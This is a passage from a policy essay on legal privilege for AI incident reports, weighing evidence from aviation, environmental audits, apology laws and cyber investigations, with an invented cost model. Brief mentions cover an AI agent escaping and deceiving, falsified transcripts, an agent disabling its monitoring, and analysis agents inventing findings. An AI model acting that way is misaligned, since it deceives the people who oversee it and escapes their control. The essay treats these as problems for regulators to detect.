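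The third step will usually require AI models, and the regulator should not rely on them too heavily. For its analysis, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. One agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Another did not make clear that the conduct of an agent it described was malicious and deceptive. A search for falsified transcripts found 96 cases but missed others that the investigators already knew about. A regulator should use models from at least two developers, none of which is the company under investigation. It should also plant known escapes in the data to measure how many each model misses, and have people read a sample of the results.

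The fifth step matters most if the statute bars derivative use. In that case, the staff who build an enforcement case over the incident should work only from the second file and never read the report. Evidence the regulator gathered before opening the report is the easiest to defend as independent of it. A small agency may not have enough experts for two teams, so a legislature that expects a small agency to do this work should allow officials to follow leads from a report.

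The second file can also help people outside the government. Under Rule 803(8) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, factual findings from a legally authorized investigation are generally admissible in civil cases unless the circumstances suggest they are untrustworthy. If the regulator publishes its findings on the incident, the logistics company could learn from them how the agent reached its servers and offer them at trial. The developer's own report would stay privileged.

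## Judging whether protection makes reports more candid

Checking reports costs the regulator money, and a reporting privilege deprives injured people of evidence. Both are justified only if developers tell regulators more than they otherwise would. None of the AI incident-reporting laws now in force includes a reporting privilege, so evidence on whether one makes reports more candid has to come from aviation, pollution control, medicine and cybersecurity.

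Much of that evidence mixes two kinds of protection. Evidentiary protection stops an opponent from using the report to prove a case, but the developer is still liable if the opponent can prove the same thing from its logs. Immunity from punishment removes the penalty even when the proof is overwhelming. If a reform gives people both and they report more, nobody can tell which protection caused the increase.

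### Denmark's aviation reports

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports. Airlines complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information. Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, writes that the authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. He was then its director of quality and analysis. Dekker and Laursen describe the same pattern in other confidential systems, where reports have dropped sharply or stopped once court proceedings threatened to expose the people who wrote them.

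The Danish Parliament responded with a new law. ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to an international aviation conference, describes what changed in August 2001. The law made it illegal to fail to report a safety problem and illegal for the authorities to disclose a report. It also barred prosecutors from charging people on the basis of what they had reported. This immunity covered only reports filed within 72 hours, and excluded accidents, sabotage and negligence caused by drugs or alcohol.

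Over the next two years, reports of problems in flight rose by more than 75%. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and averaged about 3,700 a year until 2007.

The most famous figure comes from air traffic control, where GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group, found that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of the new system, up from 15 the year before. But reports of lost separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50. The smaller increase is a better measure of candor because it compares the same kind of event in both years. If the true number of these events did not change, controllers had previously reported at most a little more than a third of them. Most of the other 930 or so reports concerned things that controllers had not been reporting before, and we can't tell from the count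 how many were important.

The reports revealed many cases in which an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway. The authority traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout, and began a campaign against it in late 2002. By Christensen's figures, such incidents in private aviation fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. Private pilots may have become less willing to report them, but there is no sign of that in the total number of reports.

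Denmark is good evidence that protection and a serious reporting program can work together, but the effect of protection alone can't be isolated, because the law introduced a duty to report, confidentiality and immunity at the same time. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, also briefed its controllers at length, let them file electronically, set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, and told people what had happened to their reports. The immunity also protected individuals who feared for their licenses, whereas an AI company has lawyers, shareholders and potentially very large damages to consider.

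The earlier collapse in reporting is easier to interpret, because confidentiality changed while the law on punishment apparently did not. It supports exempting reports from public-records requests, as California's SB 53 already does, more strongly than it supports keeping them out of court.

### Environmental audits in the American states

Differences among American states' laws created something closer to an experiment on companies. In the 1990s, more than 20 states, including Texas, passed laws to encourage environmental audits. Most of these laws both made the audits privileged and waived penalties for violations that a company found and reported, while the rest did only one of the two. Other states adopted a milder policy or did nothing.

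The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed 988 factories in all three groups of states. *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (Stoner and Miller, 1999) reports almost no difference between the groups. In states with an audit law, 78% of factories audited, compared with 82% in states with a policy and 80% in states with neither. Among factories that audited, 28% had disclosed a violation to a regulator in states with a law, compared with 29% in each of the other two groups.

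Stoner and Miller worked for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had opposed audit laws for ten years. The EPA paid for the study but did not write the questions or conduct the interviews. The survey's other limits are more serious. Only 41% of the factories responded, and the survey asked whether a factory had ever disclosed a violation, so one minor disclosure before the law passed counted as much as twenty serious ones after it. Still, a law that made companies much more candid should have produced some difference in the results.

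This may be because companies didn't trust the laws. In states with an audit law, 47% of factories that did not audit still cited the fear that a regulator would obtain the audit and use it against them.

In *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, Guerrero and Innes (2008) came closer to separating the effects of privilege from those of immunity. They followed 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003 and compared toxic emissions before and after each kind of law. Privilege reduced emissions by roughly 8 to 16%, depending on the statistical model, while complete immunity raised them by roughly 5 to 12%. Their explanation is that both protections encourage audits, which help companies fix problems early, but complete immunity also removes much of the reason to avoid violations. The journal version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes 2013), also finds that privilege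 tends to reduce pollution.

This is the most encouraging result for a reporting privilege, but the evidence for it is limited. Of the 26 states with either protection, 20 had both, four had only privilege and two had only immunity, so the estimates depend heavily on a few states and on the assumption that nothing else about them changed at the same time. Companies also reported the emissions figures themselves. And a company can reduce pollution after a private audit without telling a regulator anything.

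Khanna and Widyawati (2011) reached a less favorable conclusion in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, a study of facilities belonging to large listed companies. They found that privilege and immunity laws had no significant effect on whether companies audited, and they linked privilege to worse compliance with the Clean Air Act. The two studies' results could both be true, since a factory can emit less in total and still break more rules, but together they give a legislature little to rely on. Guerrero and Innes also cite work by the economist Sarah Stafford, who found that state protections generally made companies more likely to disclose violations.

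Counting disclosures can also mislead. Since 1995, the EPA's Audit Policy has reduced fines for companies that find, report and promptly correct their own violations, but it does not give them a privilege. The EPA cited the policy's use by thousands of facilities as a sign of success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared what companies disclosed with what the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures of reporting and record-keeping made up 91.5% of the violations companies disclosed, but only 17.0% of those the agency found. In one EPA newsletter, 511 of 600 disclosed violations were a telephone company's failures to notify authorities about batteries containing acid.

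AI developers could respond to a privilege in the same way, by filing hundreds of reports about blocked web requests and none about an agent that disabled its monitoring. The regulator would then have more reports without understanding any better what was going wrong.

The threat of inspection may matter more than either protection. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to use the Audit Policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if they had immunity for the violations they disclosed. In a smaller example, the EPA wrote to 22 steel mills in 1996, offering to reduce penalties for violations they disclosed and warning that inspections would begin the following year. Twelve mills disclosed violations, but there was no comparison group, so some might have done so without the warning.

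*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, finds no evidence that inspections increased disclosure. It compares 551 companies that used the Audit Policy with 551 that regulators had caught breaking the law. But regulators presumably caught many of the second group by inspecting them, which could hide a real effect, so Short and Toffel's finding seems more reliable.

### Apologies and cyberattack investigations

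Medicine provides a cleaner test of evidentiary protection. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have passed apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice case but give the doctor no immunity. Legislators hoped that more doctors would apologize and fewer patients would sue.

In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi tested the effect of apology laws using claims data from a single insurer, which covered more than 90% of the doctors in one specialty, according to JD Supra's *Doctors, Don’t Expect a Partial ‘Sorry’ to Reduce Liability*. For doctors who regularly performed surgery, the laws had no substantial effect on the chance of a claim or the average payment. For doctors who didn't, both went up.

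This is probably because a patient can learn of an error from an apology. A surgical patient often knows when an operation has gone badly, but a patient whose doctor missed a diagnosis may not know until the doctor apologizes. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient can still hire a lawyer and use the medical records to prove the error. McMichael and colleagues write that the laws "increase rather than limit medical malpractice liability risk".

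The study did not count apologies, so it can't show whether doctors became more candid. Most apology laws also protect only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault. For AI, the study suggests that what a developer fears may depend on whether the victim already knows about the incident. Hugging Face had already found the break-in on its own servers, so it was like the surgical patient. A logistics company that has not noticed an intruder is more like the patient with the missed diagnosis. If the developer has to tell that company about the incident, a privilege for the root-cause letter may do little to prevent a lawsuit.

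A privilege can also make an investigation less candid. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with cyberattacks. Companies often put a lawyer in charge of the response, hoping to keep its findings confidential in later lawsuits. To strengthen the claim to privilege, lawyers often told investigators not to recommend security improvements, limited the investigators' direct contact with the company's staff, and restricted who could read their conclusions. As a result, the people repairing the network could learn less about how the attackers got in.

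Interviews can show that these practices exist and why lawyers adopt them, but not how often they cause another breach. The interviews also concern an uncertain privilege that is hard for companies to qualify for. A clear statutory privilege that does not depend on lawyers might reduce the problem, but the sole-purpose test in Representative Moran's bill would probably recreate it.

None of this research measures how complete or accurate a protected account was, which is what an AI regulator most needs to know.

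| Reform or practice | Protection from evidence? | Immunity from punishment? | What researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish aviation law, 2001 | Confidentiality, and no prosecution based on a report | Yes, with conditions | Number of reports |
| State environmental audit laws | Usually | Usually | Audits, disclosures, emissions and compliance |
| EPA Audit Policy | No privilege | Reduced fines | Which companies disclosed, and what |
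| Apology laws | Yes, for the apology | No | Claims and payments |
| Lawyer-led cyber investigations | Yes, if the claim to privilege succeeds | No | Participants' accounts |

### A model of the developer's choice

A calculation with invented figures shows why a privilege might work and how it could fail. Suppose an AI agent causes an incident that would cost its developer $200 million if the developer were found liable. The developer can disclose the incident fully or keep quiet.

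If the developer discloses, there is a 60% chance that it will have to pay $200 million, so disclosure costs an average of 0.6 × $200 million, or $120 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 30% chance that it will be found out and have to pay the $200 million plus a $50 million penalty for concealment. Silence therefore costs an average of 0.3 × $250 million, or $75 million, so a developer that cares only about money stays silent.

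The legislature can change that in two ways. A privilege that makes the developer's admissions unusable might reduce the chance of liability after disclosure from 60% to 30%. Disclosure would then cost $60 million, less than silence. Or the regulator could inspect more and raise the chance of discovering a hidden incident from 30% to 50%. Silence would then cost $125 million, slightly more than disclosure without a privilege.

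These remedies affect safety differently. Without either one, the developer's cheapest option after an incident costs $75 million. The privilege lowers this to $60 million, which gives the developer a little less reason to prevent incidents. Guerrero and Innes had the same concern about weakening deterrence. Better inspection instead raises the cost to $120 million.

Their effects on injured people differ too. If the whole $200 million is compensation, victims receive an average of $60 million whether the developer stays silent or makes a protected disclosure. So if the developer would otherwise have stayed silent, the regulator learns about the incident without reducing victims' average compensation. But if the developer would have disclosed anyway, the privilege cuts that average from $120 million to $60 million.

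Immunity reduces the amount a developer might have to pay, but not the chance that it will have to pay. Suppose $40 million of the $200 million is a government fine, and the state waives it for developers that disclose. Disclosure still has an expected cost of 0.6 × $160 million, or $96 million, so the developer stays silent. When most of the liability is to private victims, waiving fines may not be enough to persuade developers to disclose.

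The model so far leaves out the most tempting option, which is to report the incident but omit the worst part. Suppose such a partial report costs the developer $20 million if nobody discovers the omission and $250 million if someone does. With a 10% chance of discovery, the report costs an average of $43 million.

| Developer's choice | Calculation ($ million) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure, no privilege | 0.6 × 200 | $120 million |
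| Silence, 30% chance of discovery | 0.3 × 250 | $75 million |
| Full disclosure with privilege | 0.3 × 200 | $60 million |
| Silence, 50% chance of discovery | 0.5 × 250 | $125 million |
| Partial report, 10% chance of discovery | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 250 | $43 million |
| Partial report, 25% chance of discovery | 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 250 | $77.5 million |

With the privilege, full disclosure costs the developer less than a partial report only if the chance of the omission being found is above about 17%. Without the privilege, that chance would have to be above 43%. The privilege therefore lowers the detection rate the regulator needs, but the regulator still has to find omissions. If it catches only one in fifty, a discovered omission would have to cost the developer more than $2 billion to make full disclosure the cheaper choice.

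Real developers don't decide this way. They care about their reputations, some of their staff would refuse to mislead a regulator, and nobody knows the probabilities in advance. The weakest assumption is that a privilege would halve the chance of liability. The apology study suggests that the reduction could be much smaller if disclosure alerts victims who can prove their case from other records.

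### Whether a legal duty makes the privilege unnecessary

One objection to protection is that legislatures can require developers to report, as California already does for some incidents. People have to file accurate tax returns even though the government can use those returns against them. On this view, a privilege rewards companies for doing what the law already requires, by withholding evidence that other people are entitled to use.

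The objection is strong where the regulator can check the answer. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans misreport only about 1% of their wages, which their employers also report to it, but about 55% of income that nobody else reports. A duty to state when an alert arrived, or how many times an agent reached the internet, resembles the duty to report wages if the regulator can compare the answer with logs and a cloud provider's records. A privilege for those facts would limit their use as evidence without making reports much more candid.

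But a reporting duty can get a developer to file more easily than it can get a full explanation. A regulator can tell when a report is missing or late, but can't easily tell when lawyers have softened an engineer's account of the cause. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that developers may comply with AI reporting mandates only in a limited or superficial way unless reporting is also in their interest. They add that reports to voluntary systems can be missing or incomplete even when those systems offer protection from liability. They recommend requiring reports of a narrow set of severe events and inviting voluntary reports of lesser ones.

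New Zealand's experience in aviation also suggests that a duty to report may not be enough, and that vague exceptions may discourage reporting. Reporting was mandatory, and prosecutors could not use the reports except in special circumstances, such as when someone had given false information or caused "unnecessary danger". According to GAIN Working Group E, the regulator believed that many people still thought twice before reporting, because the law treated even careless errors as offenses. This was the regulator's impression rather than a measurement.

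In the invented example, a duty and a privilege work better together. Suppose a new reporting law adds $200 million to the penalty for hiding all or part of an incident. Silence now costs 0.3 × $450 million, or $135 million. A partial report, with a 10% chance of discovery, costs $63 million, about half the $120 million cost of unprotected full disclosure, so the developer files a partial report. If the law also includes the privilege, full disclosure costs $60 million and becomes the cheapest choice, but the margin is so small that slightly different figures would reverse the result.

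The best answer to the objection is therefore the compromise that the *Kitchen* case suggests. The privilege would cover the explanation of an incident's causes but not the notice of the facts. The argument for a privilege is also stronger for near misses, which few outsiders will discover. The argument for any privilege would be much weaker if a regulator had excellent access to developers' systems and enough experts to use it.

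### What to measure in a trial period

Since the evidence is mixed, a legislature should try the privilege for a few years before making it permanent. A good measure of candor is the share of incidents known from other sources that developers had also reported. The number of reports will be easier to publish but less informative.

Suppose developers file 100 reports in the year before the trial. The regulator separately identifies 40 escapes through traffic records and victims' complaints, and developers had reported 16 of them. During the trial year, developers file 300 reports. The regulator again identifies 40 escapes, of which developers had reported 18. Reports have tripled, but the share of escapes identified by the regulator that developers had also reported has risen only from 40% to 45%, which could easily be chance.

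| What to measure | How to measure it | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known incidents reported | Compare reports with traffic records, victims' complaints and randomly sampled logs | Whether developers still stay silent |
| Completeness | Have experts score each explanation against a fixed list, without knowing whether it was privileged | Whether developers explain causes or only describe events |
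| Accuracy | Check a random sample of statements against the original records | Whether longer reports are also truer |
| Seriousness | Record how many reports involve harm, loss of control or disabled safeguards | Whether trivial reports explain the increase |
| Use inside the company | Ask engineers whether they could read the analysis and what they changed | Whether lawyers are restricting it to protect the privilege |
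| Cost to injured people | Track privilege claims, delays and lawsuits that fail for lack of evidence | What the added candor costs |

The fixed list for scoring completeness could draw on *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). The paper suggests that developers report near misses as well as harm, and record the causes of each incident and how they responded. It also suggests reporting when their own safety procedures failed or staff did not follow them. That last item is probably the best test of candor, because it is the one a developer has most reason to leave out.

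The regulator needs at least a year of the same measurements from before the privilege begins. It should also keep its penalties and inspection rate steady at first. If it adds a privilege, waives fines and doubles inspections in the same month, it will repeat the Danish problem and be unable to tell which change affected the reports.

A randomized trial would give the clearest answer, but there are too few frontier developers to divide into useful groups, and it would be hard to justify giving some victims less evidence than others at random. The legislature could instead introduce the privilege in stages, covering explanations of near misses in the first year and adding explanations of harmful incidents in the second. If near-miss explanations become fuller in the first year while explanations of harmful incidents do not change, the privilege is a likely cause. The regulator could also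 randomly select which reports to check in detail, since a check takes no evidence away from anyone.

Even then, with only a handful of companies and perhaps a few dozen serious incidents a year, chance could still affect the results a lot. One new model or one frightening lawsuit could change reporting more than the privilege does. The legislature should therefore decide before the trial what result would justify continuing the privilege. A reasonable test is that developers report a clearly larger share of known incidents and that their explanations score higher for both completeness and accuracy. If that doesn't happen, the privilege should end for new reports but still cover those already filed.
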